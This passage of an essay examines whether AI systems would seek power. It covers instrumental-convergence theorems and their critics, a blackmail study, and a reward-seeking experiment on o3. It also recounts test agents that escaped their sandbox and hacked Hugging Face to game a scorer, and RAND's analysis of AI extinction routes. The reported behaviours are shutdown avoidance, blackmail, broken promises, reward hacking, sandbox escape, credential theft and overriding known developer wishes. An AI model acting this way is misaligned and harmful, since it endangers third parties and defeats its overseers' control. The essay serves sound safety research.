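*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later illustrated the method with a simplified Pac-Man game that ends when a ghost kills the player or the player eats a cherry or an apple. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and one of the fruits gets it in the other four. Whenever death has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of either fruit makes survival best, so twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death.

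With this kind of counting, Turner and colleagues prove that, for most goals, one state has at least as much power as another if the first offers a copy of all the second's useful options. If two actions lead to separate parts of the world, the one that keeps more options open tends to be the best choice. A perfectly patient agent tends not to settle in any particular final state when it could reach others. Shutdown is usually a single final state in these models, so such an agent would avoid it under most goals.

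They assume that the agent always acts optimally, that it can see the whole state of the world, and that there are finitely many states. The count also gives equal weight to every reassignment of rewards, although they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals.

Even in these models, the move that gives more power isn't always the best one. In one small environment, a step north gives access to three final states, and a step northeast gives access to only two of them. North therefore gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best move for only a third of random goals and a detour for the rest.

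The definition also counts options an agent doesn't know it has. In this sense, anyone with a dollar has the power to win the lottery, because one of the tickets on sale will win. Turner and colleagues offer another version of the formula for agents with limited knowledge. Suppose an agent can reach five final states, two of them only by actions that are almost impossible to find. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it can reach the three easy states, and 0.83 once it can reach all five. Extra capability can therefore bring an agent some power even if its surroundings don't change, but only up to the limit that the available actions set.

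Turner and colleagues point out that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture, without proving it, that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Their model also doesn't establish when an agent that gains power in their sense takes it away from anyone else.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Real AI systems rarely act optimally, so Turner and Tadepalli looked for a condition weaker than optimality that would be enough. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings, such as the rewards a developer uses in training, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to the agent's death has several counterparts that lead to its survival, most settings lead to survival, whether or not the agent chooses well.

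In one example, the agent's only setting is a number from 1 to 6, and it goes to the ghost only if the number is 1, so it survives on five of the six settings. An agent that goes to the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem does apply to an agent that picks one of the three endings at random, because two of them involve staying alive.

Turner and Tadepalli suspect that AI systems will become more retargetable as they improve, since a useful general system is one that people can direct to many tasks. That seems right, and it makes the result more relevant to advanced AI than the original theorem. But "tending to seek power" can mean little here, since the random agent stays alive two times in three without wanting or planning anything. The tendency describes how many settings lead to each outcome, and it predicts what a particular AI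 will do only if the settings developers use resemble a random pick.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for the effect of training by considering all the goals that would have led an agent to behave exactly as it did in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

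Training also doesn't determine how the agent values situations it has never encountered. Krakovna and Kramar imagine putting the trained agent in an entirely new situation where it can choose to shut down. It gets the reward for shutting down only once, but it may be able to return to other states repeatedly and be rewarded each time. Shutting down is best only if its reward is higher than the reward for any of those states. If the agent is patient enough and can keep returning to n states, n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training would lead it to avoid shutdown. That is three quarters of those goals for three states and 99 percent for 99, as in the example of the doors.

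This is the result most relevant to modern AI, but it depends on several further assumptions. The agent has to learn a goal, which isn't certain. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards change a network during training but don't necessarily make it an agent that aims at reward. The agent must also be unable to get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Finally, the goal it learns must be picked at random from all those that fit its training.

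The assumption that the goal is picked at random is the hardest of these to accept, because developers choose training methods and data partly because they expect them to produce some goals more often than others. The argument also requires shutdown to be new to the agent. If a company regularly trained its AI to accept shutdown, it would restrict the reward that can vary in the proof. The AI might still behave differently when much more was at stake, but the theorem wouldn't give the probability of that.

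### A superintelligence with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have random goals, then examines which choices those goals would make rational. He finds much less instrumental convergence than Bostrom expected.

Like Carlsmith, Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what would be rational to pursue. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would just delay the milk. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who replies that gathering resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence is assuming something about Sia's desires.

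He then proves that in any single decision between two options with different expected results, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Suppose the options are to seize a weapons factory or to carry on calculating digits of π. For every set of desires that makes the factory the better choice, there is an equally likely set, with the likes and dislikes reversed, that makes the digits better. Sia's desires can also concern how she spends her time, so even if the factory would help her calculate faster, she might hate to interrupt her work.

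He does find three biases when Sia has more options or makes a series of decisions. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results has an expected value close to the average, so it is less often the best option. In his example, Sia chooses the most predictable of three actions 38 percent of the time and the least predictable 29 percent. It isn't clear that this bias favours seeking power, because developing new technology or making Sia cleverer could make the future harder to predict.

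Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. There are three possible results: she keeps her desires and gets the first prize, keeps them and gets the second, or changes them and gets the first. If she values each result independently at random, there is a two-in-three chance that her favourite is one in which she keeps her desires. Gallow expects the same reasoning to apply to many other decisions, and regards the tendency to preserve one's desires as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. It could matter a great deal, because an AI that wants to keep its goals has a reason to resist retraining.

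In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because once an agent gives up a goal, it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. They may be right about what rationality requires. But an AI that plans ahead to produce paperclips could still predict, before its goal changes, that losing interest in paperclips would lead to fewer of them.

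The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize each day for 30 days, and the game ends when she takes one. If her preferences among the prizes are random, the first has only a 1 in 30 chance of being her favorite, so she will almost certainly wait. This agrees with the theorems of Turner and colleagues.

It isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can stop and stay alive or play a round of Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice after each round she survives. If the game can last up to ten rounds, she has eleven plans, and ten of them involve pulling the trigger at least once. If she were equally likely to adopt any plan, she would very probably risk her life. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better technology, greater intelligence or more resources.

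He also doubts that the three biases would lead Sia to get rid of humans. A world without people might leave her with fewer choices, because other agents constantly force her to make decisions. An action can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

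Gallow's results and the shutdown theorems conflict less than they appear to. Real shutdown orders usually resemble the room with doors much more than Russian roulette, because complying ends all the AI's later choices and refusing keeps at least some of them. The bias Gallow finds towards keeping later choices open therefore gives some reason to expect an AI to resist shutdown. Both sets of results give much weaker support for the idea that an AI would seek money or machines, and neither addresses weapons specifically. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which still relies on instrumental convergence, concedes that Gallow's analysis doesn't support a bias towards self-preservation.

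His assumption of random desires could also make AI look safer than it is. Many of Sia's possible desires concern trivial details of what she is doing, and power is no more useful than anything else for satisfying those. Companies want AIs that get results, such as a finished product or a profitable business, and money and computers help with goals like that. The even odds for Sia therefore don't apply to an AI that a company has trained to get results.

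### Useful power and catastrophic power

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case against relying on the theorems. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argued that the leading ones face five challenges. He returned to the subject in June 2026. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

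- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last of these would make catastrophe likely. Most people seek some power, but very few want to rule the world. The employees in Carlsmith's example don't steal from their companies, and Thorstad similarly wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

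A common reply is that an AI might be misaligned and so lack these scruples. He answers that misalignment can be very mild. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To be dangerous in the required way, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or want something so much that it outweighed everything else the AI cared about.

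Researchers have found many cases of AI systems learning the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in sight, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks we can learn little about a superintelligence from such examples, because the systems were very simple and language models already understand why this behaviour is wrong. To test a well-known thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and explained that its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

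This counts against the old story of a machine that misreads its instructions, as does the example of the robot sent for paperclips. It is weaker evidence about an AI with other goals, because a system can explain morality very well without acting on it. GPT-4o also had nothing to gain from giving the wrong answer.

### What counting goals leaves out

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems. The first is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as seeking control over humanity. If an AI is already trying to disempower people, the theorems help explain why they might be unable to switch it off, but not why it would try to disempower them in the first place. The theorems apply equally to an AI that keeps its options open in order to help people or save the whales. The best response is that an AI determined to avoid shutdown has at least one reason to want control over whoever can switch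 it off. But it might only need to keep a backup copy somewhere, and how far it would go to avoid shutdown depends on what else it cares about.

His next objection shows how much the results depend on the way the model divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most goals would lead the agent to go there. In the earlier example, an agent that could choose among 99 states in Dreamland or three outside would go to Dreamland 97 percent of the time.

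If this prediction is right, developers could make AI much safer by telling it about Dreamland. If it is wrong because a clever agent would see that all those states are nearly the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want, and it can't show that they would avoid shutdown either. A defender of the theorems could reply that states in the outside world differ in ways that goals usually concern, such as the number of factories or paperclips. That is plausible, but it assumes something about which goals AIs will have, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such an assumption.

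The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to those two outcomes would turn him into a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her, most rearrangements of his values make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to commit a crime.

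It's hard to find an answer to this in the original theorem, which doesn't cover how an agent gets its values. Krakovna and Kramar offer a partial answer, which is that training may leave an AI's values undetermined in situations unlike any it has met. Thorstad's upbringing didn't cover every possible crime, but he learned to care about people in a way that carries over to new cases. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AIs do the same, and counting possible goals can't resolve that disagreement.

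The philosopher Sharadin objects to an even earlier step. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, such as making the goal more probable or acting in a way that fits it. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

### When power is close to absolute

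The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks that the critics are right about the existing proofs but that the original idea contains some truth. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he pictures an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. He defines power as the ability to influence how probable the outcomes are, so an agent that can bring about a wider range of probabilities has more power.

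He assumes that the agent maximises its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. An observer knows nothing about the agent's goals except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. A "wider range" can mean several things, and these meanings lead to different predictions about which of two positions an agent with unknown goals would choose.

| How the more powerful position compares with the other | Chance that the agent prefers it |
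|---|---|
| It offers everything the other does, and something extra | More than 50% |
| It lets the agent do better whatever the agent wants | Practically 100% |
| It offers everything the other does and something extra, but for different outcomes | At least 50% |
| It expands the other's range in every direction, but for different outcomes | More than 50% |

According to Tarsney, survival always belongs in the first row if a living agent could produce the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. It usually belongs in the second row as well. Money, energy and computing power come close to belonging there, since they help with most things an agent might want. An agent would run a small risk to get something in the second row. Tarsney admits that both examples are idealised. Gallow would add that an agent might care about the difference between being dead and doing nothing.

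Real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others, so they often fit none of the rows. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions so that the ranking always predicts which one an unknown agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the rest equally likely.

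An agent that is happy with everything except one terrible outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome, to the second, where the outcome has a chance of about 8 percent. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 25 percent chance of success instead of 11 percent. Someone who knew nothing about the agent's goals could not predict its choice by working out which position is more powerful.

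The difficulty disappears when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Absolute power rules out no outcomes, so it is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent wants. Nobody could have it in practice, but a position very close to it would be almost as attractive. According to Tarsney, most agents who could reach such a position would be tempted to, unless they already expected an excellent future without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. If many powerful agents held each other in check, the best position any of them could hope for would involve serious risks and sacrifices, and the theory would predict much less about their behavior.

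This supports MIRI's view of motive if MIRI is right about how much a superintelligence could achieve. The analysis doesn't show that an AI could ever gain near-absolute power, so it can't also support that part of the argument. It does show that two of the four links would tend to hold or fail together. The more easily an AI could get wide access, the more reason it would have to want it, and strong defences and capable rivals would reduce both its ability to get access and its reason to want it.

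Tarsney allows that an AI might be averse to seeking power, and such an AI might turn down even a very good opportunity to gain it. He notes that if we know nothing about an AI, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. He doesn't argue that real AIs will have random goals or that making them safe will be difficult. But he says that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

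### From useful options to lethal means

The claim that more options are useful to most agents is well supported, at least for patient agents that can get them without giving up much. But much more is needed to conclude that a particular AI will seek power over people. Bales points out that an agent can become able to do more without anyone else losing power. Tarsney adds that power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

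An AI will seek power over people only if it wants things they would stop it from having, and wants those things more than it minds overriding those people. Even then, it might seek only limited power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nations, which seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries.

The theory gives still less reason to expect an AI to seek lethal means in particular. Money and computers come close to the second row of the table because they are useful for nearly everything. A pathogen is useful for very little except killing or threatening people, and looking for one could expose the AI and lose it the options it already had. A weapon would be worth seeking only if the AI saw people as a serious obstacle and saw killing or threatening them as better than the alternatives.

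An AI could gain the power to kill without looking for weapons. For example, it could grow rich legally and come to own laboratories and power stations. Whether a superintelligence would gain this power depends more on how strongly it wants general resources than on whether it ever wants to hurt anyone.

A superintelligence would reliably gain this power only if it nearly always had a motive to seek it. The theorems imply that it would only if training leaves an AI's goals close to random, or if near-absolute power is easy enough to gain that it would tempt almost any agent. But the danger is a real possibility if training even sometimes produces an AI with ambitious goals and weak scruples. The theorems don't rule this out, and how often it happens depends on what AI systems learn.

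## What AI models have done when more access would help them

Evidence about what AI systems learn comes from staged tests, experiments on training, and a real attack in which hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's computers.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several developers access to email at made-up companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of trials. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models sometimes cancelled the alert that would have brought help.

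Anthropic designed these scenarios to leave the models few good options, and the plots resemble a lot of the fiction in the models' training data. So the study shows that a model could choose a harmful way to keep its position, but not how often one would do so in ordinary work. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real (55 percent of the time) than when it wrote that it was probably in a test (6.5 percent).

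Good results are hard to interpret because models can notice that they are in a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 had to choose between the coding style a user wanted and the one a grader wanted. It treated the choice as a test and followed the user.

### Learning to please the grader

That transcript comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. The study concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might come out of this trying to do what its users want, or trying to do whatever it expects a grader to reward, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader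 rewards what the users want.

To test whether a model favored OpenAI's grader or OpenAI's leaders, the researchers gave models false beliefs about which style of code each liked. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader liked one style and the leaders liked another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then wrote code in the style it thought the grader liked, the model was favoring the grader. The styles differed in trivial ways, such as single or double quotation marks, because a model has no other strong reason to prefer one.

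They did this with four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI model, taken at different points in its reinforcement learning and without any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later snapshots sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the grader was in conflict with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the snapshots differed much less. So the training hadn't simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

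The researchers then ran a test with moral content, in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was more honest than the other one when it thought honesty would be rewarded. Training had made its honesty depend much more on what it believed about the grader. This works well if the grader is right and always present, but it is very bad if the model notices that nobody is checking. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

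All the study's tests involved coding or similar tasks, and the trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. The method also doesn't distinguish between a model that treats approval as an end in itself and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, a difference that matters a great deal for predicting what a model would do with more power. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it. One attempt on one other model doesn't overturn the result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this effect.

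*Physics of RL*, which studies a simplified mathematical model of training, proposes that reward-seeking becomes more likely to emerge as companies use reinforcement learning to train their models on more kinds of work. If training mixes 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward just 1 percent of the time, while the habit of working out what the grader wants can earn one on every task. In the model, this habit can start out extremely rare and still become dominant if the tasks are varied enough.

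But sincerely trying to do what people want also works on every task, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over helpfulness. Reward-seeking gains its advantage when graders mistakenly give high marks to bad work, which benefits a model that aims for high marks but not one that aims to help. How much reward-seeking companies get may therefore depend on how many such mistakes their graders make, as well as on how varied the training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, which could help researchers test these arguments.

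### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task asks an agent to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. Some got around those limits, found one another and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 percent ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

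According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for its messaging system. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) calls the immediate consequences limited, but adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

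The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. The company locked them out two days later and went to the police without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, while investigating an alert about its own network. According to *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that summer that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has recorded dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions.

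Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is the best evidence on the agents' motives. It lists the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest hour, and most agents gave several.

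| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored, or access to the scoring system | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or login details that agents could share | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
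| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents cared so much about the scoring because many of them had impossible tasks. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden answers anyway. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check whether they had used the right method, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

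They were wrong about the scorer: OpenAI's version checked only the answers, so they could have got perfect scores days earlier by submitting what they already had. Early reports said the attack had raised their scores, but OpenAI later found that it hadn't.

The table may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning, and they didn't have time to check its work closely. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove non-public information from their report.

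### Answers or power?

Most of the agents were trying to pass a test. In the same analysis, about 60 percent acted mainly to learn about the scoring, and about 30 percent mainly to find solutions or records. At most about a tenth acted mainly to get access or login details, although two thirds mentioned them.

Even so, the search for access grew well beyond what any one task required. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and login details because these might be useful to the group. Many couldn't explain how attacking Hugging Face would help. The agent that became a key coordinator of the attack hoped to find something new in old records and thought it could help the others.

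This is fairly close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted about resources, but their prediction that AIs would protect their own survival held up poorly. Several agents ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to gather information for the rest. Most had little time left or thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they weren't giving up much. One that still had a very large budget agreed after some pressure, reasoning that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". OpenAI had trained its agents to work together on some tasks, which may explain part of this.

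The incident also resembles Bostrom's example of the AI that takes over the world to keep checking on its one paperclip. The agents already had their answers, and they attacked another company to be more certain the answers would count. Carlsmith thought the risk of losing the paperclip would deter that AI, but the agents had much less to lose, because their task was impossible and they had almost no chance of passing honestly.

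A test ends, though. One agent had assigned others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they had to break into. When they found none and access no longer seemed useful, it appeared to lose interest in the attack. An AI told to make a company grow for ten years would have no such stopping point, because there would always be another system that might help. Whether an AI's goal can ever be finished matters much more in practice than whether it wants power for its own sake or as a means.

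### A motive, a lapse or a metaphor

Security specialists tend to blame OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that such test environments are "notoriously insecure". She noted that OpenAI had left this one connected to a service for downloading software, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect their systems from the internet. OpenAI had also switched off protections that it gives its customers. It later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, and found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100. Kapoor and Narayanan also see such incidents mainly as a security problem.

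This explains why the agents could get out, but not why they tried. The later test shows that the motive wasn't a fixed feature of the models, since different instructions and surrounding software removed most of it. That is encouraging, but it means safety depends partly on companies taking care with both.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that training itself gives an agent the motive to break rules. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 20 if a monitor catches it breaking a rule. If honest methods work 80 percent of the time and a forbidden method works 90 percent of the time, the forbidden method earns 1 more point on average before penalties. Breaking the rule then raises the agent's average score only if the monitor catches fewer than 1 violation in 20. If the task is impossible to do honestly and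 the forbidden method works half the time, the gain before penalties is 5 points, and breaking the rule raises the average score as long as the monitor catches fewer than 1 violation in 4.

An agent trained under such rewards may come to treat safety rules as obstacles, and ignore what they show about what its developers want. More training can then make the agent better at avoiding the monitor. Baum is arguing about what training could favour, and doesn't show what OpenAI's model learned. But OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the model, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often, and that the training had reinforced this.

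Others think the story depends on misleading human terms. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport describes such an agent as a loop in which a program prompts a language model for the next step, carries out the reply, sends back the result and prompts it again. He argues that language models produce plausible text, which is different from text that respects human norms, so the loop will sooner or later do something terrible. He compares it to strapping a weed cutter to a dog. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, nobody says it has gone rogue, because the mistake was attaching the machine. He adds that nobody fears a rebellion by Tesla's self-driving software or AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, though both do extraordinary things.

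Newport is right that the agents' language proves very little. Their written reasoning is full of phrases like "OH MY GOD" and talk of sacrifice, but a system that learned from human writing would produce these whether or not it felt anything. However, his explanation that the agents were merely unpredictable fits their behaviour badly. Unpredictable agents should have gone wrong in many unrelated ways, yet 97 out of 100 went after the same thing, though partly because they were reading one another's messages. He also gives little weight to reinforcement learning, which he considers too crude to instil human norms, but even if it is, it can still teach a model to chase high scores.

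One of his readers made a better objection, that the paperclip-making AI in the thought experiment doesn't go rogue either. It does what its makers built it to do and disregards anything they failed to specify. The motive link requires only that an AI change its behaviour in whatever way best serves some end, which is why Højmark and colleagues defined reward-seeking by how a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs. That definition would apply equally well to a very simple system, if it had beliefs about graders.

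The suspicion that OpenAI enjoyed the attention doesn't change the evidence that the outside investigators examined in August. The security expert Marcus Hutchins described the company's July disclosure as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. That may be a fair description of the press release.

I think the most likely explanation is that training rewarded success and the environment failed to contain the result. Together, these explain more than either does alone.

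### From these agents to a superintelligence

The agents knew that they were doing something OpenAI didn't want. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often said so, and found no case in which one concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Thorstad's test of GPT-4o didn't show whether a model that knew its makers' wishes would respect them when it had something to gain by not doing so. These agents mostly didn't respect them, so a superintelligence that understood its makers' wishes perfectly might not either.

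The agents' scruples sometimes affected what they did. At least one refused to take part, and another kept its stolen login details but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. During the campaign to break into the company's servers, one agent asked the board for permission to send a dataset's owner a polite email requesting access. Another vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first complied. Carlsmith warned that an AI with many routes to its goal can usually find one that its rules don't cover, which appears to have happened here.

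The incident is hard to turn into an estimate of how often agents attack. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face out of the tens of thousands that took the test, or a few percent at most. But of the 533 agents on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent joined. The higher figure is more relevant to what agents do when they find an opportunity. However, nearly all of these agents were copies of one model and were influencing one another, so they are closer to a single observation than to 533. A model with different training might have ignored the board entirely.

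The incident involved no weapons, and the investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The server-room scenario in the blackmail study is the only one of these cases in which a model's choice could kill someone, and that person was fictional. These cases are strong evidence that AI systems sometimes seek forbidden access when it would help them, but they provide almost no evidence about whether AI systems would seek the means to kill.

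It also doesn't settle how a much more capable system would behave. OpenAI now rewards its models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which could eliminate the behaviour long before anyone builds a superintelligence. But the behaviour could also continue unseen if models learned to tell when graders were watching, and the o3 experiment shows how that might happen. Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and says it might be the last.

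If a superintelligence turned out to be a reward-seeker, its creators might be able to satisfy it easily by giving it high scores. In Carlsmith's terms, its peaceful option would be very good. That would depend on whether it cared only about the scores it was due to receive or also about making sure nobody could ever lower them. An AI of the second kind would have a lasting reason to want control over the people who grade it. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process itself. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses how such motives could lead to human disempowerment, though it calls its analysis speculative. No experiment has yet shown which kind of reward-seeker today's training tends to produce.

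## How computing ability could become the means to kill

The agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained login details, private data and control of some computers. None of that can kill anybody by itself. To kill, an AI must control something physical, such as a weapon, a laboratory, a chemical plant or a city's water and electricity supply. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, tried to work out whether an AI could gain such control and what it would need to do so.

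### Three ways to kill everyone

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Vermeer, together with an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They also ignored any disaster that left survivors, since even a few thousand people might eventually repopulate the planet.

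The team examined three threats that people already worry could end humanity.

| Route | Main obstacles | RAND's conclusion about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Safeguards on launch, and too few warheads to reach everyone | No plausible way for an AI to cause it |
| Pathogens | Many physical steps, then survivors who isolate themselves | Possible, but the team couldn't tell how likely |
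| Deliberate heating of the planet | Production on a huge scale, hidden from monitors | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The nine nuclear powers have just over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer thinks some people would survive even if an AI launched all of them, because the explosions couldn't reach everybody, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all the world's farmland. The AI would also have to bring about a launch. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND's report considers three ways this could happen: a government gives an AI a role in its nuclear decisions, an AI deceives the officials who make those decisions, or an AI takes control of nuclear systems without permission.

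Disease could kill a larger share of humanity, but extinction requires an extremely high death rate. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994 percent. Vermeer's team thinks a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

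Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough either, because people could move towards the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer estimates that making the whole planet uninhabitable would take a smaller mass of these gases than the mass of plastic people produce each year. An AI would have to arrange this production while hiding it from international monitors.

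So RAND's test of its hypothesis was inconclusive. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. He opposes stopping AI development over this risk and would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch more closely for pandemics and invest in AI safety research.

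### Killing many people

RAND's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

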